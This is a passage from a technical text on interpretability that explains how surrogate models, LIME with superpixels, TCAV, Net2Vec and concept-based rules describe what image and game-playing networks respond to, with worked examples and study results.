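Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, used settings in this way to find out when networks fail. Their networks estimated the direction of a driver's head and located points on the face. One set of rules for such a network, applied in order from the top, was:

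1. If the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, the network is wrong.
2. If it is turned by less than 13.34 degrees, the network is right.
3. If it is tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30, the network is wrong.
4. If it is tilted by 60 degrees or less, the network is right.
5. Otherwise, the network is wrong.

The list can be shortened because rules 3 and 5 together cover every head tilted by more than 60 degrees that is not covered by the first two rules. The network therefore fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned by at least 13.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60. An engineer can estimate how often drivers hold their heads in these positions, which is much harder to do from a collection of photographs the network got wrong.

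Rules for real photographs are harder to get because nobody knows the simulator settings that would match them. Fahmy and colleagues took real photographs that a network had misread and grouped them by which neurons had contributed most to the output. For each group, they searched for simulator settings that produce pictures with a similar pattern inside the network. They then looked for nearby settings where the network fails and others where it succeeds, and fitted rules to distinguish the two.

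The search is designed to favour variety, because if every failing picture happened to show a blue-eyed person with a turned head, the rules might include eye colour even if only the head turn caused the failures. In the parts of the simulator's range that the rules marked as unsafe, accuracy dropped by up to 80 per cent. Training the networks further on new pictures from those parts improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

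These rules predict whether the network is right, not which answer it gives. For an ordinary surrogate, one would record the network's answer for each picture instead of whether it was right. Either way, the rules can only use features that the simulator's designers made adjustable. If a network makes mistakes on faces with glasses and the simulator has no setting for glasses, the rules will either miss the problem or attribute it to something else. The rules also describe the network's behaviour on drawn faces, and apply to real faces only as far as the network responds to both in the same way.

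### A driving system's object list

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) studies a car whose perception module turns sensor readings into a list of objects. A planner, a neural network trained on 80 hours of expert driving, receives this list. It generates several possible paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and selects the best.

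A surrogate of this planner could use features such as the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead, the car's speed, and whether a cyclist is nearby. A tree might then predict whether the selected path slows the car down. The list varies in length from moment to moment, so φ has to condense it into a fixed set of features, which loses information. For example, a tree given only the nearest vehicle's distance cannot reproduce the planner's reaction to the second-nearest vehicle.

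Such features are more likely than most to be relevant, since the planner receives the object list as input. Kenny and colleagues instead read concepts from the planner's hidden activations, but two of their tests on closed courses show how a surrogate based on that list could go wrong.

In one test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, whom the perception module had detected. But the planner had no suitable inputs for representing cyclists and chose paths that would have led to a collision. A separate set of safety rules overruled the planner and stopped the car. A surrogate fitted to the car's movements would have contained the rule "if there is a cyclist ahead, stop", which described the car's behavior but not the planner's. Explaining the planner requires fitting the surrogate to the paths that the planner selects.

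In another test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and it stopped at the same place after the team removed the cone. The driver had blamed the cone, and a surrogate fitted to those drives could easily have led to the same mistake. The concept readings suggested that the planner was responding as if there were a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. With an object list, it is easy to delete the cone, run the planner again, and add the result to the data for fitting the surrogate.

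### Networks with many outputs

A network that only assigns labels to photographs doesn't output a list of objects to use as features. Its probabilities for the other labels could serve as features for explaining its probability of "dog", but they explain very little. The probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of "dog" always equals 1 minus the sum of the others. A surrogate that used this weighted sum would have an R² of 1, but the reader would learn nothing about how the network recognizes dogs.

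In the survey by Houben and colleagues, Schwalbe suggests networks with richer outputs as an alternative, because people can study how the outputs vary together. Her example is the network in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which names the scene in a picture and marks objects and their parts, materials and textures. No existing collection of pictures had labels of all five kinds, so Xiao and colleagues combined several, for a total of 57,095 pictures. At each training step, they drew pictures from one collection and adjusted only the layers relevant to its labels.

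With outputs like these, a surrogate for the scene label can refer to things in the scene. For each kind of scene, Xiao and colleagues listed the objects that their network found in at least 30 per cent of the pictures. The lists included washers for laundromats and cars for indoor garages. A small decision tree could predict the network's scene labels from such objects, and a reader would understand every branch.

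This would not show that the network recognises laundromats by their washers. The scene label and the object labels come from separate branches that share most of their earlier layers, and neither branch receives the other's output. The scene branch might respond to rows of round doors, or to the lighting. The shared layers make it more likely that both branches use similar information, but the tree alone cannot show that they do.

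The outputs also contain mistakes, which vary greatly between the five kinds:

| Output | Number of labels | Correct | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 365 | 70.9% of pictures | – |
| Object | 335 | 77.1% of pixels | 23.4% |
| Part | 152 | 46.9% of pixels | 28.8% |
| Material | 26 | 84.5% of pixels | 54.2% |
| Texture | 47 | 35.1% of pictures | – |

Overlap is the area that both the network and people marked, divided by the area that either marked, averaged over labels. Large, common things such as walls and sky fill most of the pixels, so the network can label 77 per cent of pixels correctly and still do badly on rarer objects. These results come from a 2018 network. *Deep Grouping Model for Unified Perceptual Parsing* (2020) reports that further training alone raised that network's texture score to 57.4 per cent.

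Some outputs are misleading in ways these scores do not reveal. The network's combined outputs describe beds as mostly fabric instead of wood, because bedding covers the frame. If a surrogate used "fabric bed" as a feature, readers would understand the phrase, but the feature would refer to a bed covered in fabric, not one made of it.

### Features from a second network

People can apply the same idea to a network that gives only one label by running each picture through a separate detector and using its named outputs as features. The detector might have a fixed list of labels, like the network of Xiao and colleagues, or it might be a vision-language model, which can check a picture for anything described in words.

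The features then describe what the detector finds in the picture. The explained network may not use any of this information, and the two networks do not even share their early layers. Even a network that receives a detection directly may not use it, as with the planner that could not represent the cyclist and did not act on the detection it was given.

Detection errors can further distort a surrogate explanation. Suppose a network gives the label "kitchen" a probability of 0.90 for every picture with a kettle and 0.10 for every other picture, and half of the pictures contain a kettle. With a perfect kettle feature, a weighted sum gives the kettle a weight of 0.80 and reaches an R² of 1. If the detector misses 20 per cent of the kettles and reports a kettle in 10 per cent of the pictures without one, the best weight falls to 0.57 and R² to 0.49. The network's behaviour is unchanged, but the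 surrogate makes it look less consistent and less dependent on kettles than it is.

Now suppose that the detector never makes a mistake about ovens, which are larger than kettles, and that ovens appear in 90 per cent of the pictures with a kettle and 10 per cent of those without. A surrogate that uses only the oven has an R² of 0.64. A decision tree limited to one test would therefore choose the oven, even though it has no effect on the network's answer. People could discover this error by labelling the kettles in a sample of pictures by hand and refitting the surrogate. But if nobody had included kettles among the features, the oven would remain the best feature available, even with a perfect detector.

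## What can be done when the input is only pixels?

Most photographs come only as pixels, without simulator settings or a list of objects, and a single pixel makes a poor feature. A weighted sum of all the values in a 224 by 224 colour picture would have 150,528 weights, too many for anyone to read, and determining them all would take at least as many runs of the network.

Using only a few pixels would not help, because the same position shows different things in different pictures. Suppose a global decision tree began by testing whether the red value in row 112, column 80 is above 0.6. That pixel might be part of a dog's ear in one photograph and part of a lawn in the next, and a small movement of the camera would put the ear somewhere else. The test might match the network's labels fairly often, for instance if most of the dogs in the collection are reddish brown and stand in the middle,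 but we would still learn very little from it about how the network recognises dogs. Frosst and Hinton avoided this problem because their digits were centred.

A local surrogate explains a single picture, so a given pixel always shows the same thing, such as the ear at row 112, column 80. But one pixel has almost no effect alone. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, note that the information in a picture generally lies in the relationships between many pixels, so altering one is unlikely to change the network's answer. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, point out that people cannot tell from a single pixel which part of the picture it came from or what it depicts. Hiding a patch of several hundred pixels can change the answer, and people can often see what the patch shows.

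### LIME for pictures, step by step

LIME uses such patches, superpixels, as its features. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the standard software does with a picture:

1. It cuts the picture into superpixels. The default program for this, Quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour, and groups points that lie close together. Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had about 60 superpixels on average.
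2. It makes 1,000 altered copies of the picture. For each copy, it tosses a coin for every superpixel and hides those that come up tails by painting them in their own average colour. A list of ones and zeros records which superpixels are still visible.
3. It runs every copy through the network and notes the probability of the label in question.
4. It gives each copy an influence that depends on t, the share of superpixels hidden: exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²)). A copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden counts 0.98, one with half of them hidden counts 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden counts 0.14.
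5. It fits a weighted sum of the ones and zeros to the probabilities, and usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive weights.

The surrogate is less local than its name suggests, because almost none of the copies closely resemble the original. With 60 coin tosses per copy, about 99 per cent of the copies have between 20 and 40 superpixels hidden. The weights therefore describe how the network responds to pictures with roughly half of their content missing.

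### Why the cuts matter

A small example shows how much the result depends on where the region boundaries fall. A network scores a portrait for the label "face", and two regions of the picture matter, one containing the eyes and the other the mouth. To keep the arithmetic simple, the surrogate uses each on-off combination of these regions once, with equal weight.

| Visible | Network | Weighted sum |
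|---|---|---|
| Eyes and mouth | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Eyes only | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mouth only | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The network's output averages 0.6 with the eyes visible and 0.2 with them hidden, so the eyes get a weight of 0.4. The mouth gets 0.4 for the same reason, and R² is 0.89. The resulting explanation, that the eyes and mouth matter equally, is true.

Now suppose the program cuts the eyes into two regions, and the network needs to see both of them before the eyes count. There are eight combinations instead of four. Each half of the eyes gets a weight of 0.2, the mouth gets 0.3, and R² falls to 0.71. The mouth has become the most important region, although the network has not changed. More cuts make the problem worse:

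| Regions covering the eyes | Weight of each | Their sum | Weight of the mouth | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.62 |

With two halves, a reader could recover the original 0.4 by adding the weights, but with four pieces even the sum is wrong. The mouth's weight changes too, because the mouth contributes more when the eyes are visible, and with more pieces the coin tosses rarely leave all of the eyes visible. If either half of the eyes had been enough for the network, the halves would still have received 0.2 each, but the mouth would have received 0.5. The halves' weights alone therefore don't show whether the network needs both halves or only one.

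Garreau and Mardaoui prove a general version of this result. Take a model that outputs 1 if a given shape is fully lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel correctly gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each of them gets a weight of roughly 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ when distant copies count almost as much as near ones. The weight is therefore halved even if only a sliver of the shape falls into a neighbouring superpixel. Runs of the standard software on a handwritten digit agreed with the theory.

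Real networks respond to many combinations of parts, so a weighted sum of superpixels often fits them badly. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020), in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation*, measured LIME's fit on six photographs and found R² values between 0.35 and 0.74. For a chameleon that the network recognised with probability 0.99, LIME's weighted sum gave 1.63, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

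Shi and colleagues blame the coin tosses, which treat neighbouring superpixels as unrelated even when they belong to one object. They instead sample only single superpixels and groups of two or three adjacent ones, which raised R² to between 0.89 and 0.99. But those scores come from a different and much narrower set of altered pictures, so they don't show that the new surrogate describes the network better.

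### Choosing the regions

If the cuts matter this much, the program that makes them should be chosen as carefully as the surrogate. Schallner and colleagues were among the first to compare such programs. They trained a network to detect malaria in pictures of blood cells, and it classified 96 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 85 infected cells that the network had recognised, they marked the parasite by hand and compared the marked area with the region that LIME ranked first. The average overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.52 with Quickshift's default settings and 0.89 after they tuned it. It was 0.96 with SLIC, which produces compact superpixels of similar size, and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed.

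Schallner and colleagues tuned the settings to maximise this overlap, which favours the tuned versions. The overlap also measures agreement with a person, and the network could in principle have relied on something other than the parasite. But the network was the same in every case, so only the regions caused the difference between 0.52 and 0.98. They do not recommend one method for everything, since small, uniform superpixels suit a small parasite but would probably do worse on large, irregular shapes.

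Pihlgren and Främling compared the choice of regions with the other choices in such methods. They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, with three networks. They scored each explanation by blanking out the picture in ten steps, first starting with the pixels ranked least important, then again starting with those ranked most important. The score is the difference between the network's average probability in the two series. With a good explanation, the probability stays high in the first series and drops sharply in the second.

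With a grid of 49 squares, LIME scored 15.0 per cent on average. Three other ways of calculating importance from the same kind of altered pictures scored between 14.6 and 15.8. Replacing the squares with SLIC superpixels raised LIME's score to 17.4, so the regions made a larger difference than the formula. The number of altered copies mattered more than either. With 50 random copies for the 49 regions, LIME scored 6.8, compared with 24.1 for 400 copies and 25.8 for several thousand. A weighted sum cannot be fitted reliably with barely more copies than weights, which is also why single pixels are unworkable as features. Pihlgren and Främling caution that nobody knows whether their score reflects how useful an explanation is to people.

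#### Scanned documents

Superpixels group pixels of similar colour on the assumption that they belong together. On a scanned page, this groups bits of white background and splits words. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 400,000 scans to train a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to sort scans into 16 types. They then used LIME to explain its answers for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused, and changed only the regions LIME worked with. One set of regions came from text-recognition software, which draws a box around each piece of text.

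They measured consistency, which is how similarly two runs of LIME on the same page rank the regions (1 means identical rankings), and R², which is the surrogate's fidelity. For the insertion score, they masked everything and then restored the regions from most to least important, so a high average probability is good. For the deletion score, they masked the regions in the same order, so a low average is good.

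| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 rectangles | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page cut by a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

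Text boxes beat both kinds of superpixel on every measure. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to regions that match the structure of a document, but the table only partly supports that explanation. Consistency seems to depend mostly on the number of regions. The plain grid, which is drawn without regard to the text, has the highest consistency of all. It has only 16 regions, and fewer regions need fewer altered copies. Adding hundreds of small background regions to the text boxes made them less consistent than SLIC.

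The insertion and deletion scores are better evidence for the text boxes, which beat the grid on both. But both scores worsened when the rest of the page was added as one more region, with insertion falling from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rising from 0.031 to 0.359. Some of the text boxes' advantage may therefore come from leaving the background out of the explanation.

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME could expose a known fault. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code specific to their type, and earlier studies found that covering these codes greatly reduces networks' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 pages. With SLIC superpixels, it ranked the code in the top five on only five of those 15, and the code's average rank on the other ten was about 39. A code is so small that a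 superpixel usually merges it with its surroundings.

The comparison is one-sided because the 15 pages were picked by their text-box explanations, and nobody looked for pages where only SLIC found the code. But an engineer looking at the top five superpixels would have missed the code on two thirds of these pages.

#### Outlines of whole objects

For ordinary photographs, the counterpart of a text box is the outline of an object. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) took these outlines from Segment Anything, a network trained to mark the separate objects in a picture, which often marks an object's parts as well, such as a car and its doors. Their method arranges the outlines in a tree and fits the surrogate using the largest ones. It can then split the most important of these into their parts and fit the surrogate again.

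One study compared object outlines with four superpixel methods on 100 photographs, with all of them adjusted to produce about 21 regions per picture. Each explanation used up to three regions. Hiding those regions changed the network's label for 72 pictures when they were object outlines, and for 33 to 44 when they were superpixels. When only the explanation remained visible, the network kept its label for 77 pictures with outlines and 68 to 79 with superpixels, so outlines had no clear advantage on this test. The outline explanations were also less compact than the superpixel ones, and hiding a larger area is more likely to change a label.

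The difference was clearer in a study with 87 people recruited online, who rated explanations of 20 pictures from 1 to 5. Object outlines averaged 4.16, and the superpixel methods between 1.99 and 3.25. People evidently find a whole object, such as a guitar, easier to understand than an irregular piece of one. The ratings do not show that the network treats the guitar as a unit, and Knab and colleagues warn that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how a model works. They also expect the method to work less well on specialised images, where recognising a meaningful region takes expert knowledge that a general-purpose network lacks.

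### What hiding a region does

Even with better outlines, LIME usually cannot remove a region from an image, because most image classifiers need a value for every pixel. It has to replace the region's pixels with other values, and the network then responds to those values as well as to the missing content.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a ResNet-50. The network labelled a flatworm with random patches missing as a "crossword puzzle", which the black squares resemble. With half of the patches missing, predictions across the collection shifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of a picture was black, most predictions had little to do with what remained visible.

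When parts of an image are masked with black squares, a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs partly explains how the network reacts to the squares. To measure how fill colour affects LIME, Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight different colours and compared the highest-ranked regions. For the ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones did.

 

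One example in *LIMEtree* shows how much the choice of fill colour can matter. A network labels a picture of a husky "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 per cent. When all but one of the picture's 11 regions are painted in their own average colours, the probability is still 77 per cent, but when the same regions are painted black, it drops to 9 per cent and the top answer becomes "Siberian husky". Switching from average colours to black also reverses the order of the two most important regions, whose weights change from 0.41 and 0.33 to 0.30 and 0.33.

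Average colours look more natural than black, but they can fail to hide anything. Garreau and Mardaoui show why for a model that is itself a weighted sum of pixels. LIME's weight for a region is then

weight = sum over the region's pixels of (model's weight for the pixel) × (pixel value − fill value)

If the region has one even colour, every pixel already equals the average, so all the differences and the weight are zero. A cloudless sky would get a weight of zero however strongly the model relied on it. Edges between regions also remain, and may have helped the network recognise the dog in the husky picture.

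*LIMEtree* questions a well-known example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which snow in the background seemed to influence the label of a husky. Snow painted in its average colour is off-white and still looks like snow, so hiding it this way tests very little. The objection applies more to the standard software than to the original example, because Ribeiro and colleagues describe painting hidden regions grey. If anything, failing to hide the snow would make its weight too small.

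Milder changes keep the altered pictures closer to real photographs. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, blurred regions, added noise or changed their contrast instead of painting over them. They also tried measuring each copy's closeness to the original by visual similarity instead of by the number of hidden regions. They then explained 25 pictures and distorted versions of them. The explanations of a picture and its distorted version were always more alike, on average, with the new measure of closeness than with the usual one.

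Similar explanations can still be wrong. A blur too weak to affect the network would give every region a weight near zero, so two such explanations would be almost identical. Kleinlein and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger distortion hides more but makes the picture less natural.

Some networks let one remove part of an image entirely. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a set of tokens, each labelled with its position, so one can leave out the tokens for a hidden region without having to choose a fill colour. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a transformer treated this way usually kept its original answer, or gave a related one, even with large parts of the picture missing. Hiding the regions that LIME ranked highest also changed the transformer's answers faster than hiding random regions did, whereas for the ResNet-50 there was little difference.

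Someone who can only send in pictures and read the answers can't leave out tokens, because that requires changing how the network runs. For networks that need complete pictures, Jain and colleagues found that training with randomly blanked patches reduces the problem. But this produces a new network, so any explanation describes that network rather than the original.

### Why regions do not carry over between pictures

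Superpixels are specific to a single picture, even if the picture is segmented perfectly and the regions are hidden perfectly. Region 17 may be an ear in one photograph and a piece of sky in another, so the finding that "region 17 adds 0.4" does not apply to the next photograph. Superpixels therefore do not suit a global surrogate, which needs features that mean the same thing in every input. The squares of a fixed grid keep the same positions in every picture, but like single pixels, they can contain anything.

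To find out whether a network generally relies on snow, someone would have to explain its outputs for many pictures, look at the highlighted regions and count how many show snow. A program can do part of this work by grouping regions that produce similar activations in the network, but people still have to decide what each group has in common.

A superpixel feature also has only two values, "as in this picture" and "hidden", so it cannot express that the eyes are closed. Some properties don't belong to any one region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so listing visible and hidden superpixels cannot identify it as the reason for the label.

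### Turning game frames into lists of objects

Pixels can yield features that carry over from one image to another if the same objects keep reappearing in the same form, as they do in old video games. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) built surrogates for networks that had learned to play 13 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Each network's output is an action, such as moving left.

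Their φ is a short image-processing program that needs no training. It takes the most common colour in a frame as the background, then groups touching pixels of the same colour into sprites, the term for movable figures in a game. It records each sprite's position and calculates its velocity by comparing the frame with the previous one. In the game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks, the features include the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle. A decision tree then predicts the network's action from these features.

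Like superpixels, sprites are neighbouring pixels grouped by colour. But the program can recognise the same paddle in every frame, so a rule about the paddle's position applies to the whole game and the surrogate can be global. Sieusahai and Guzdial also prove that the original frame can be rebuilt from its sprites. Two different frames therefore never have the same set of sprites, and converting frames to sprites discards nothing that the network might be using.

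The researchers fitted the trees to 25 recorded games per title and tested them on five others. In the 11 titles with simple graphics, the tree chose the same action as the network in 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of frames. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the recorded games differed only in how many moves the player waited at the start, so the test games may have closely resembled the ones used for fitting. When the researchers made the games more varied by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time, agreement ranged from 65.3 to 98.5 per cent. In Space Invaders it dropped from 99.5 to 65.3 per cent.

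The method did worse in two games with more complicated sprites. Without the added variation, agreement was 67.8 per cent in Demon Attack and 58.0 per cent in Boxing. A boxer's moving arm keeps changing the shape of the sprite, so the program treats one boxer as many different objects. The features also give each sprite's position on the screen but not its distance from other sprites, which matters a great deal in Boxing. Even in Breakout, the ball and paddle merge into a new sprite when they touch because they have the same colour.

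Sieusahai and Guzdial tested whether the networks respond to the features that the surrogates rely on. They altered the sprites that mattered most to a surrogate, in this test a collection of 100 trees instead of a single one, and ran the network on the result. The network changed its action in 72 per cent of cases on average, from 41 per cent in Asterix to 95 per cent in Ms Pacman. That suggests some agreement between the network and the surrogate, but it is hard to say how much without a comparison with equally large changes to unimportant sprites.

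The researchers also did not test whether people can read the trees. They show the first three levels of the Breakout tree, which mostly concern the paddle's position and movement and are easy to follow. The complete trees may be far larger, because the researchers used the software's default settings, which don't limit a tree's depth.

The approach depends on figures with uniform colours and no perspective. In a photograph, light and shadow give one dog many colours, and the dog may share some of them with the sofa behind it. Sieusahai and Guzdial expect that newer video games, such as StarCraft, would also need a better way of finding objects, because each pixel in them can differ in colour from all its neighbours.

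## How are named concepts read from a network's hidden layers?

A network that recognises dogs in ordinary photographs has to work despite the light and shadow that make a sprite-finding program fail. Its hidden layers may therefore already contain the features a surrogate needs, such as a reliable signal for fur. But the activations are unlabelled, so people have to find the signal themselves, usually using examples.

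### From examples to a concept vector

To find the concept vector for stripes in one layer of a network, one can proceed as follows:

1. Collect pictures that show stripes and pictures that do not.
2. Run them all through the network and record the layer's activations h for each.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. Its weights, one per neuron, form the concept vector v.
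4. For a new picture, compute v·h by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold t, stripes count as present.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, and that v = (2, −1) and t = 0.5. A picture with activations (0.6, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, which is above t, so it counts as striped. A picture with activations (0.3, 0.4) scores 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is below t, so it does not. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of neurons.

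Repeating this for each concept gives the surrogate's features φ(x). The surrogate can use either the yes-or-no answers or the scores, which keep more information but have an arbitrary scale. For example, doubling the vector and threshold to (4, −2) and 1 would classify every picture the same way but double every score, which would halve the concept's weight in a weighted sum. The scores therefore need a common scale before the weights of different concepts can be compared.

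A more flexible classifier would often separate the examples better, but it might learn to detect the concept itself, much as a new network could learn to find stripes from raw pixels. Its success would then reveal little about the layer. Rabold and colleagues add that the method should keep similar concepts close together, so that "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "car".

### TCAV: does the output respond to the concept?

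*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept vectors of this kind and a test called TCAV. The test measures whether the network's score for a label rises when the activations move slightly in the vector's direction.

Suppose that, for one zebra picture, the "zebra" score rises by 3 for each unit of the first activation and by 1 for each unit of the second. Moving in the "striped" direction, (2, −1), then changes the score at a rate of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so the score rises. For another picture the two rates might be 1 and 3, which gives 1 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −1, so the score falls. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive. A TCAV score of 0.8 means that moving in the "striped" direction raises the "zebra" score for 80 per cent of them, but it does not measure by how much.

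Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit each concept's vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures as the contrast. They keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used network, this check removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

Defining a concept may take only a few examples. Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, TCAV ranked "arms" as more important for the label "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. It also rated the concept "female" as highly relevant to "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

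These findings are plausible, but that is only weak evidence that they are right. Kim and colleagues ran a better test. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with captions written across them, and varied how often the captions were wrong from network to network. They then removed the captions and measured how far each network's accuracy fell, to see how much it had relied on them. TCAV scores for the objects and the captions closely matched this result. When 50 people instead judged from highlighted pixels whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

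TCAV examines one concept at a time and does not predict the network's outputs, so it is not a surrogate, but it can help someone building a surrogate choose which concepts to include.

### Net2Vec: where is the concept?

A surrogate that uses spatial relations also needs the location of each concept. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) obtains these locations from convolutional networks, in which a layer applies each filter at every position in the picture to produce a coarse map of activations. Net2Vec sets the strongest 0.5 per cent of a filter's activations to 1 and the rest to 0, and learns one weight per filter. Applying the weights at each position gives a mask of the area where the concept appears. A second version averages each filter's map and predicts only whether the concept is present.

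Fong and Vedaldi tested whether a single filter would do as well as a learned weighted combination of filters, using Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts. They mainly studied AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. In its last convolutional layer, the learned weights marked a concept's area at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts, and detected its presence at least as well for 88.1 per cent. Of the 133 concepts that the weights detected less well, 103 appeared in at most 20 training pictures.

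Single filters can also be misleading. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so a surrogate that used it as a feature named "sheep" would be wrong about many pictures. Combinations of filters need not be large. When they were used to mark areas of a picture, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

Because every concept has a vector in the same layer, people can compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The closest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a similarity of 0.81. The vector for "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", but with a similarity of only 0.17, so such arithmetic works loosely at best.

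### From masks to rules about faces

Rabold and colleagues built a complete surrogate on masks like these. Their networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, had to sort the normal and mixed-up faces mentioned earlier. After further training on 18,002 such pictures, each network classified more than 99 per cent of 1,998 test pictures correctly. The surrogate came from four steps:

1. **Masks.** For each kind of part (eyes, mouth and nose), the researchers used 452 pictures with the part's area marked to train and validate concept vectors. They averaged the vectors from repeated runs and chose the layer where the part was easiest to find.
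2. **Positions.** In each new picture, they kept the largest area marked as nose and the largest marked as mouth, as well as the two largest marked as eyes, and took the centre of each.
3. **Relations.** One part counts as above another if it is higher and the sideways distance is at most twice the vertical distance. They defined "left of" similarly. An eye 27 pixels to the left of the nose and 25 pixels higher is both above it and left of it.
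4. **Rules.** A program called Aleph learned rules from 100 pictures, 50 for each of the network's two answers, chosen because the network was least certain about them. Aleph starts from one face, writes the most specific rule that fits it, and drops conditions to make the rule more general. It then sets aside the faces that the rule covers and repeats the process with the rest.

All the resulting rules require a nose and a mouth. The remaining conditions were:

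| Network | Further conditions for "face" | Fidelity | Disagreements in 1,998 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Nose above mouth, another part above nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| AlexNet | Another part above and left of nose, and above mouth | 99.05% | 19 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Nose above mouth, another part above nose | 99.75% | 5 |

The fidelity is surprising given how poorly the masks fitted. Their overlap with the marked areas was as low as about 0.22, and was 0.35 for eyes in VGG16. But the rules use only the masks' centres, which can be right even when the overlap is low. For example, a square mask centred perfectly on a square nose, but with sides twice as long, has an overlap of 0.25.

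The fidelity is also weaker evidence of how the networks work than it seems. The parts swap among four positions, two at the top, one in the middle and one at the bottom. A nose with a mouth below it and another part above it must be in the middle, which leaves the bottom for the mouth and the top for the eyes. The rule for VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 therefore solves the task correctly. Since the networks also solve it more than 99 per cent of the time, the rule must agree with them on nearly every picture, however they reach their answers.

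For example, a network could always be right by checking only that both eyes are at the top and the mouth is at the bottom, because the nose could then only be in the middle. A rule that mentions the nose would match the network's answers perfectly, even though the network never uses the nose. Finding the nose in a hidden layer shows that the information is available there. Showing that later layers use it requires testing completeness or deliberately changing the activations. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check completeness, and call their pictures "rather constructed".

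The 100 pictures used to learn the rules were among the 1,998 used to measure fidelity. This overlap is too small to explain such high scores, so the ease of the task explains much more of them.

### A harder case: birds

*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea without positions or relations. It reads each concept from the layer that predicts it best, then fits a decision tree or a logistic regression to the network's outputs. It can also handle a concept with several values, such as shape, without splitting it into yes-or-no questions.

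The first test used dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on black. One network classified shape, and another classified both shape and size. With concept labels for only 100 pictures, their surrogates reached a fidelity of 100.0 and 99.3 per cent respectively. But both networks were always right, so fidelity here equals accuracy, and any correct solution would have scored 100 per cent.

On dSprites, the concepts relevant to each network's task were easy to read from its layers, while irrelevant ones, such as position, were hard to read. This suggests that training had removed much of the irrelevant information. Kazhdan and colleagues also report a fidelity of only 24.5 per cent for a surrogate based on Net2Vec in the shape task. Guessing among the three shapes would score about 33 per cent, so that version was probably a poor test of Net2Vec.

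Kazhdan and colleagues then used photographs of 200 bird species. The network identified 82.7 per cent of the test birds correctly. The surrogate, which could use 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, had a fidelity of 74.4 per cent. They conclude that the network must rely on information outside these concepts.

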